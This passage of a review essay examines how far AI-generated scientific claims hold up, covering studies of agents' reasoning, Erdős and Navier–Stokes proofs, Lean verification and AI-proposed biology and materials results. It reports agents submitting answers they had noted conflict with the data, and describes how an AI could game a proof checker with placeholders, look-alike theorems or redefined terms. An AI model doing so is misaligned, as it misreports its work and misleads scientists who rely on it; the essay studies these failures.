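To study the reasoning, the researchers turned the log of each sampled run into a graph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. It then drew arrows between them in a second pass, for instance from a hypothesis to its test, from the test to its result, and from the result to any hypothesis it contradicted. It had to back every label and arrow with a quotation from the log. The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns, such as untested claims (hypotheses that no test addresses) and ignored evidence (results that the agent never uses).

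| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| The agent stated a claim and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests addressed one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, an agent had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how the hydrogen atoms are arranged. The structure it proposed would produce a signal from six hydrogens, but the spectrum showed a signal from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

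The 68% is the share of runs in which agents ignored evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it. The revision rate among runs that contained a refutation would be more informative, and it must be higher than 26% unless every run contained one.

Ignoring evidence also does more harm in some tasks than in others. Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural domains (82% of runs) and least often in the domains where something was hidden (60%). Yet they did best on the procedural tasks and nearly reached the maximum score on the more closely guided ones. Many tool outputs in a routine workflow probably need no response. The 60% figure is more worrying because those tasks can be solved only by using the results. In the same domains, 63% of runs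 contained an untested claim.

#### The model and the software around it

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that sends prompts to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Ríos-García and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, and in the other it makes tool calls in a fixed format.

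They then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the faults and that developers will have to train the models to reason differently.

That conclusion is broader than the comparison behind it. Both scaffolds are simple loops, and neither requires the agent to state how a new result affects its hypothesis, so the small effect does not show whether protocols that require this would help. The 1.5% also refers to task success, while the figures for ignored evidence come only from ReAct runs, because those logs contain explicit reasoning. In 773 logs that two experts labelled by hand with a different scheme, the choice of model made more difference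 than the choice of scaffold for most recorded behaviours, which gives the conclusion some further support.

In another experiment, which shows more directly how agents hold on to mistakes, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run and let a fresh agent continue from there. In the ion and molecule tasks, replaying one or two good opening steps did not help, and only a nearly complete successful run did. When the agent inherited the late steps of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less in these tasks but stayed at 40% or more in the machine-learning task, where the agent predicts properties of materials. The researchers conclude that faulty reasoning anchors the agent. In the ion task, though, the replayed steps also used up some of the limited sample, so anchoring may not fully explain the drop.

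#### How far to trust the figures

Newer models have since replaced all three language models, and the exact rates may not hold for them. A language model labelled the logs, including some from its own runs. On 25 logs, its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time, which suggests that individual labels are usually reliable.

The overall averages are harder to reconcile with the results for individual models. An appendix reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each ignored evidence in 88% of runs, and that they revised a belief after a refutation in 4% and 1%, respectively. If the three models contributed equally to the averages, GPT-OSS-120B would have had to ignore evidence in only 28% of its runs and revise in 73%. The paper also describes the models' reasoning as similar in structure, which does not fit such a large difference. The general finding that these agents often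 failed to act on their own results is better supported than any of the percentages.

### Taking the evidence away, or reversing it

Another way to test whether an agent relies on its data is to change the data and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't require an annotator to interpret the agent's reasoning. In October 2026, Zhang and Li did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells.

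They made edited versions of the data for each question. In one, they shuffled and renamed things without changing the evidence. In another, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene the question was about. In a third, they reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different cell type, so that the data supported a different answer option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had the intended effect. The agents received the same prompt every time and did not know about the edits.

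| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reported that withdrawn data could not decide | Followed reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% |
| Biomni, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% |

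The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. Biomni is a scaffold for biomedical research. Shuffling changed the Claude agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so the other changes reflect the evidence.

After a withdrawal, the three Claude Code agents reported in 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One question asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the data. The agent noticed it was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

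Reversing the evidence is a harder test because the data then support a different answer. The same agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. By that measure, the accuracy of the Claude Code agents fell from 95% to 41%.

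A careful biologist might also keep PECAM1, since decades of work support it as a marker and one odd dataset could be mislabelled, but would be expected to mention the conflict. Most of the runs that kept the original answer did not mention it. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions (67%).

Each run also had to state whether the data supported its answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the data. Readers could often have learned from this statement, but not from the answer alone, that the data did not fully support the answer.

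Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude Code agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, their accuracy barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Hiding the names also removes other clues, but the most natural reading is that the agents had been favoring remembered biology over the data.

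The problem is narrower than the headline figures suggest. On four synthetic genetics problems, where the agents had little to recall, changing the data changed their answers about as often as two runs on the same data agreed. Their accuracy was low, but the errors came from imprecise analysis, not from holding on to a known answer. Agents may therefore respond more to the data on questions nobody has studied. The risk is greatest when new data contradict something well known, which is also when a wrong answer will look most plausible.

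The study is small. All 18 of its single-cell questions came from one benchmark and forced the agent to pick an option. The study used much newer models than Ríos-García and colleagues did but measured something different, so comparing the two cannot show whether agents have improved.

### AI rarely says no

An agent that never considers the possibility of no effect has no alternative to its preferred claim. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how often language models propose that an effect or relation is absent. They extracted the research puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 models for hypotheses.

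A text classifier then identified the null hypotheses. Human authors seldom proposed them, and every model proposed them even less often, including "deep research" systems, which can search the web and could in principle find the background that makes a null result interesting.

The study is better known for its survey, in which 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated AI hypotheses based on their own papers. They rated each hypothesis on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. They did not judge whether AI rejects ideas often enough, and the finding about null hypotheses depends on the classifier. That finding also covers only what models propose without prompting. A model that never proposes "compound K does nothing" unprompted may still recognise that result when the data show it.

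The survey also provides evidence on how models judge hypotheses. Three models rated hypotheses on the same 1-to-9 scale as the scientists. Their scores clustered a little above the middle and correlated only weakly with the scientists' scores, at 0.35 or less on every dimension. Explicitly encouraging the models to use the ends of the scale increased the spread by only 0.33 points. This matters for AI scientists that use a model to screen their own ideas, because a reviewer that gives almost everything a fairly good mark will not stop many weak claims.

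The human judges were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their existing work, and rated those ideas as more likely to be true. Having scientists select the ideas would therefore correct for some of the models' leniency, but not for a shared preference for familiar ideas.

Bao and colleagues also applied their classifier to the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling for years, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models, noting that it was steeper in medicine, where AI use is higher. Timing and a comparison of two fields are weak evidence for this causal claim. Journals, funding and research topics also changed after the pandemic, and the analysis does not show which papers were written with a model's help.

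### Possible causes

#### Training for agreeable answers

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, and that models therefore learn to drop qualifications. They cite ChatGPT-4.5 as evidence because it was available only as a research preview and broadened fewer conclusions than most of the other new models. But one model is little evidence, and we can't tell from its preview status how much of this training it had received. Peters and Chin-Yee would also have to explain why the Claude models, which are also trained on preferences, broadened conclusions less.

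Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that training on preferences affects models' ideas as well as their wording, because it pulls models towards consensus. They report that 12 models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses in two fields of natural science. But models trained on much the same literature might converge without preference training. The paper shares two authors with the study by Ríos-García and colleagues and cites its results, so the two are not independent support.

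A wish to please users better explains why AI agents word findings broadly than why they hold on to them. In Zhang and Li's experiment, no user had said they were hoping for PECAM1.

#### A published record of positive results

Scientists publish successes more readily than failures, and language models learn from what scientists publish. Bao and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation for the shortage of null hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues add that papers rarely describe the ideas abandoned before a result, so models are trained on few examples of someone giving up a hypothesis. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists. The study shows that records of failure are useful, although the system was a specialised predictor and not a language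 model.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give language models the starting information from 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for each trial's probability of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes. The paper predicts that the models will be too optimistic about trials that failed, but this has not yet been shown.

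When the gene names were replaced to hide them, the same agents, with the same training, followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs. They could abandon an answer once nothing they remembered competed with the data. For these questions, knowledge of particular facts explains more of the agents' failure to change their answers than a general lack of practice at being wrong.

#### Rewards for finished tasks

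Most tests of scientific agents score the final answer against a fixed key. Zhang and Li examined this kind of scoring in cases where the evidence had been reversed. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, a run that followed the new data scored lower than one that ignored it. AI judges that could read a condensed record of the analysis did no better, because they graded against the same key.

If developers train or select models by such scores, they will favour agents that produce the expected answer regardless of the data. Zhang and Li studied the scoring of finished runs, not model training, so it is unknown whether this has shaped current agents.

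The answer format did matter. When the options included a statement that the data were insufficient, the credit Claude Code agents received for the original answer after a withdrawal fell by more than half, while their accuracy on intact data stayed the same. Some of the agents' apparent stubbornness therefore came from having no option to answer "cannot tell". The extra option did not solve the problem of reversed evidence, where the data support a different answer from the one the agent remembers.

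## Mathematical claims and what checking left of them

One false step refutes a mathematical proof, and a computer can sometimes find that step within hours, whereas laboratory claims have to wait for new experiments. Several AI-generated claims in mathematics have been confirmed or withdrawn within a day. But fast checking mainly helps to settle whether a proof is correct, and the first widely noticed correction was about whether the results were new.

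### Ten solutions that were already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists many of them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Weil was amplifying a more careful post by the mathematician Mark Sellke that described the ten problems as "listed as open".

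Bloom called Weil's post a "dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Weil later deleted the post.

A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) made a narrower claim. In one chapter, Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke list ten problems with previously published solutions and ten others with partial progress in the literature. The first ten did have solutions, so that part of the earlier claim survived, but GPT-5 had found them in existing papers rather than producing new proofs. That is still useful, since mathematicians had been spending time on problems that someone had already solved.

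The site's labels never reliably showed whether a solution was new. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people had rediscovered or verified solutions that were years old.

### From 700 open problems to five new solutions

Google DeepMind later searched the site systematically and counted what remained at each stage. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 problems marked "open" to Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI verifier filtered the proofs, and human experts then graded those that remained.

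| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked "open" | 700 |
| Candidate solutions after AI screening | 212 |
| Candidates that experts could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The experts found 137 of the 200 gradable candidates wrong. Another 50 were valid for the problem as worded but did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask, because he sometimes worded problems ambiguously. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which the agent had either located or rediscovered. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published idea without crediting it.

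Within a week of publishing the first version, the team reclassified Problem 935 as a rediscovery, which reduced the number of new solutions again, to five. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously.

Most of the narrowing happened before the announcement, because the paper's abstract already separates new solutions from known ones. It also concludes that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult. A headline about 63 correct proofs would have been accurate but very misleading.

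### What a proof assistant checks

Experts had to read all of Aletheia's candidates, but a proof assistant can do part of that work. In Lean, the one most often used for AI-generated proofs, the author writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. The proof writes the two numbers as 2k and 2m, so their sum is twice the whole number k + m. Lean expands this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and a few axioms. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

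An AI system can still try to cheat by filling a gap with a placeholder, proving a similar-looking theorem, or redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program called Comparator. It compares the submitted statement and all the definitions behind it with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator, and the isolated environment in which it runs.

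If Feng and colleagues' 200 candidates had been written in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong ones. It would have accepted the 50 that answered a different question, if their formal statements contained the same misreadings, as well as correct proofs of known results.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier automated search that resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems. They count only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. Part of Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. The search disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

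**Novelty.** In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, which another system then formalised in Lean. Liu reports that one of these problems, Problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but people have to judge whether the result is important. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, thirty expert referees assessed 39 AI submissions, including their novelty, exposition and citations. Such reviews cover more than a Lean check does, but they are subjective and have to be repeated for each new system.

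### Fixing the test in advance

Readers also cannot tell from a correct proof how many attempts failed. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody knows the success rate. He added that companies often do not disclose their costs or how much mathematicians helped.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these problems. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting. He judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The choice is subjective, but he made it before the test began.

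Each conjecture has a fixed Lean statement, and a system must prove either the statement or its negation. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no network access and no human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

One of Astra's two results concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could be very close to colourable with two colours and still need infinitely many. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are sufficient if the graph is close enough. The Lean proof establishes only that some such degree of closeness exists. The argument behind it seems to give a specific formula, but Lean has not checked that stronger claim.

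Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third result because it exceeded the fixed budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, Astra's disproof of Problem 1, a question from 1931, came to $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra had planned its work using a budget display that showed more money left than there was.

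The team also made attempts with Astra outside the rules, often with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and resolved five of the conjectures. Astra solved two of those five in only one of three attempts each, so a single run can miss a solution that the model sometimes finds. But reporting only the five solutions would omit 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures.

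A model that finds a correct argument but cannot formalise it in Lean gets no credit, so the benchmark may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The benchmark also dates quickly. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, listed 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

### Results that stood

Some AI-generated results have needed no narrowing. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture from 1946. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in a plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, a limit that grows only slightly faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements that exceed this limit.

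Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, according to Liu. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that Fields medalist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. Mathematicians have since improved on the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

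In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send points to points. It holds that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place. A single map that breaks this rule refutes the conjecture, and anyone can check such a map by algebra. Others verified Alpöge's three-dimensional example in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

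The example disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, which is what Alpöge claimed. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open.

In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices of twelve sizes for which no example was known. These are square grids of +1 and −1 in which multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. A computer can check this directly. The Jacobian and Hadamard results were easy to confirm because each consists of an explicit object. The unit distance result took more work because people had to follow a long argument.

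### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move. The question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

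OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) makes a more specific claim than the announcement's opening. Of the four statements in the official formulation, proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force. This fits the official wording, but Liu points out that it does not settle the case with no external force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

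About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the run cost millions of dollars. The proof is AI-generated, but people guided the search. After the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups.

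Lean checks the logic of the proof's roughly 230,000 lines, but someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they match the informal claim. If a definition of smoothness or energy were wrong, for example, Lean would have verified a proof of something else. Liu reports that by November mathematicians were disputing whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one.

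They were also disputing the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on the same family of problems. By 15 August they had proved that the Euler equations with an external force can break down, and verified the proof in Lean. Scientific American reports that the English explanation their language models produced was barely readable, so they began rewriting it before publication. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved.

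Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed research directions from this unpublished work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was released, and it recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that a formal proof cannot show where the ideas came from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces both teams' work to earlier results by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

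The same question had come up in August, when OpenAI released ten results with a Lean proof for each. Researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians later signed a statement criticising OpenAI for releasing the Navier–Stokes proof without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier research.

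### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had written them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The claims listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

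About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in two others that depended on it. It also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, assumptions and a citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's November report credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

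The 17 affected manuscripts make up about 2% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because experts had hardly begun to read the rest. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI system that searches for errors in written proofs, found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his own group's systems, and the 11 papers address prominent problems, so they may not be typical of the other 711.

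Passing an AI review is also much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than passing Lean. OSVerify found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checks with other AI systems had found none. OSVerify misses errors too. In a test that deliberately used weak models, it caught 58% of the invalid First Proof solutions when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

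Mathematicians who sampled the manuscripts judged them differently. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen were better at citing other people's work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious.

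Sutherland also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which is more than most announcements include. But it published only the results it judged significant, so the number of manuscripts does not give a success rate.

The outcome is still unclear for the most famous claims. International Business Times reported in October that mathematicians had not confirmed them and that the independent advisory group consulted by OpenAI had not endorsed them. In November, Liu still wrote that many of the results would be milestones "if correct".

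Two even larger claims followed on 20 November. Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released a short note and a Lean formalisation reported to be 17 million lines long, instead of a conventional paper. He and Buckmaster also posted an AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an external force. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but when Liu wrote his notes, nobody had independently checked the proof and its numerical part was still unpublished.

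## Biological and materials claims that waited for experiments

Laboratory work is needed to determine whether a powder is a new compound, whether a drug protects the eye, or what an enzyme does inside a virus, because a proof assistant cannot settle such questions. In the four cases below, developers announced a result while at least one important part of it still depended on experiments or on specialists who had not yet seen the data.

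### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

The targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed which ingredients to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots then mixed and heated the ingredients and measured each resulting powder by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software can compare the measured pattern with the one the target should produce. If the target made up less than half of the powder, another program chose a new recipe.

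The count of 41 therefore depended on software's interpretation of diffraction patterns. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned those interpretations within days. He needed no new experiment because the patterns were in the published paper. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then examined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

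One objection was that the automated fits were unreliable. The software adjusts a simulated pattern to match the measured one as closely as possible, but even the closest match can be poor, which may mean that the powder contains something else.

The other objection concerned disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Leeman and colleagues found that the A-Lab's predictions neglected this possibility, and that many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known disordered ones. For example, calculations might predict a crystal in which magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. If the two metals instead mix at random across those positions, the powder has the predicted chemical formula but a simpler structure, and chemists may have known that mixture for decades. The two versions can have nearly the same diffraction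 pattern, with only a few weak extra peaks from the ordered one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but it gives less support to the count of 41 new compounds, which depends on how reliably the method recognises a new compound.

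The claim that a robotic system can plan, carry out and revise syntheses for 17 days still stands after the dispute. The claim of novelty failed under reanalysis, and the identity of some of the powders was also in doubt. More sensitive diffraction measurements could still show that particular products have the predicted ordered structure, so the reanalysis does not prove that every target is impossible to make.

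### A hypothesis that matched unpublished work

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents, built on the company's Gemini models, that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes three biomedical tests of the system. The most widely reported one involved a question that José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had already answered in work they had not yet published.

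cf-PICIs are a family of DNA elements that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can move to other bacteria. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It consists of a shell holding its DNA and usually a tail that attaches to the host. The puzzle was why nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in different bacterial species when a phage tail normally fits only a narrow range of hosts. Laboratory work over several years had shown that a cf-PICI builds its own shell and then picks up tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria.

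The researchers gave the co-scientist the question and some background. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses, with their own answer at the top. According to the BBC, Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. News reports described the AI system as having solved in two days a problem that had taken scientists a decade.

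New Scientist then pointed out that the system's background material included a 2023 paper from the same group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. That paper had already reported that these elements take tails from phages, so the system had to add that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

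That is a much smaller step than the headlines implied, but it was not trivial. The group had spent some time looking elsewhere for the explanation, and the right answer was first on the list, so nobody had to search through many guesses to find it. Penadés also said that one of the other hypotheses was new to his group and worth testing.

The comparison of the co-scientist's two days with the researchers' decade is the weakest part of the account. Most of those years went into experiments that established what cf-PICIs are and how they move, and the co-scientist did none of that work. The researchers also gave it a well-posed question, which they could write only because of what they had learned. The relation itself has held up because laboratory results supported it before they asked the system. The AI's contribution was smaller than it first appeared, since it proposed a correct extension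 of published findings that it had been shown.

### A glaucoma drug for dry macular degeneration

Robin is an AI scientist from FutureHouse, the non-profit that later spun out Edison Scientific, the developer of Kosmos. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues reported that it had identified a novel treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. The experiments came after Robin had proposed the treatment.

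The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows and digests debris shed by the light-sensing cells, deteriorates in dry macular degeneration. After reading the literature, Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more, and suggested candidates. People tested them in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results and proposed the next round. An early hit blocked Rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested other drugs of the same type, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma.

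The cells were ARPE-19, a line derived from the pigment epithelium of a single donor and grown in dishes for decades. The experiment measured how much fluorescent material they took up. A follow-up experiment showed that ripasudil increased the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism and drug target.

Ripasudil increased uptake in ARPE-19 cells in a dish. This does not show whether the drug would do the same in an ageing human retina, whether enough of it would reach the back of the eye, or whether more uptake would slow the loss of sight. The paper reported no experiments on animals or patients with the disease, so "treatment" was too strong. The same abstract also calls ripasudil a "therapeutic candidate", which fits the evidence. ABCA1 activity also rose with the drug, but to establish that as the mechanism,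 researchers would have to block ABCA1 and see whether the effect disappears.

From the start, Ghareeb and colleagues made a narrow claim of novelty, that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of macular degeneration. Rho kinase had already been linked to the disease in 2015, when Zandi, Nakao and colleagues reported that blocking one form of the enzyme reduced the growth of abnormal blood vessels in the eyes of mice, a model of the wet form. Robin's contribution was to connect ripasudil, an approved drug, with a particular function of these cells in the dry form.

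Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans and analyses, but it also relied on people to carry out the experiments. A clinical trial could still show that ripasudil works, and the trial would start with more safety information than usual because doctors already use the drug in the eye.

### An enzyme next to a row of repeats

In the most recent case, on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's model had "autonomously discovered" the system, which occurs mainly in phages. Disputes began within days over what the system does, whether it was new and who discovered it.

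The system has three components. The first is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The other two, found beside the enzyme's gene, are a partner gene of unknown function and an array of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The array resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd series of repeats and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

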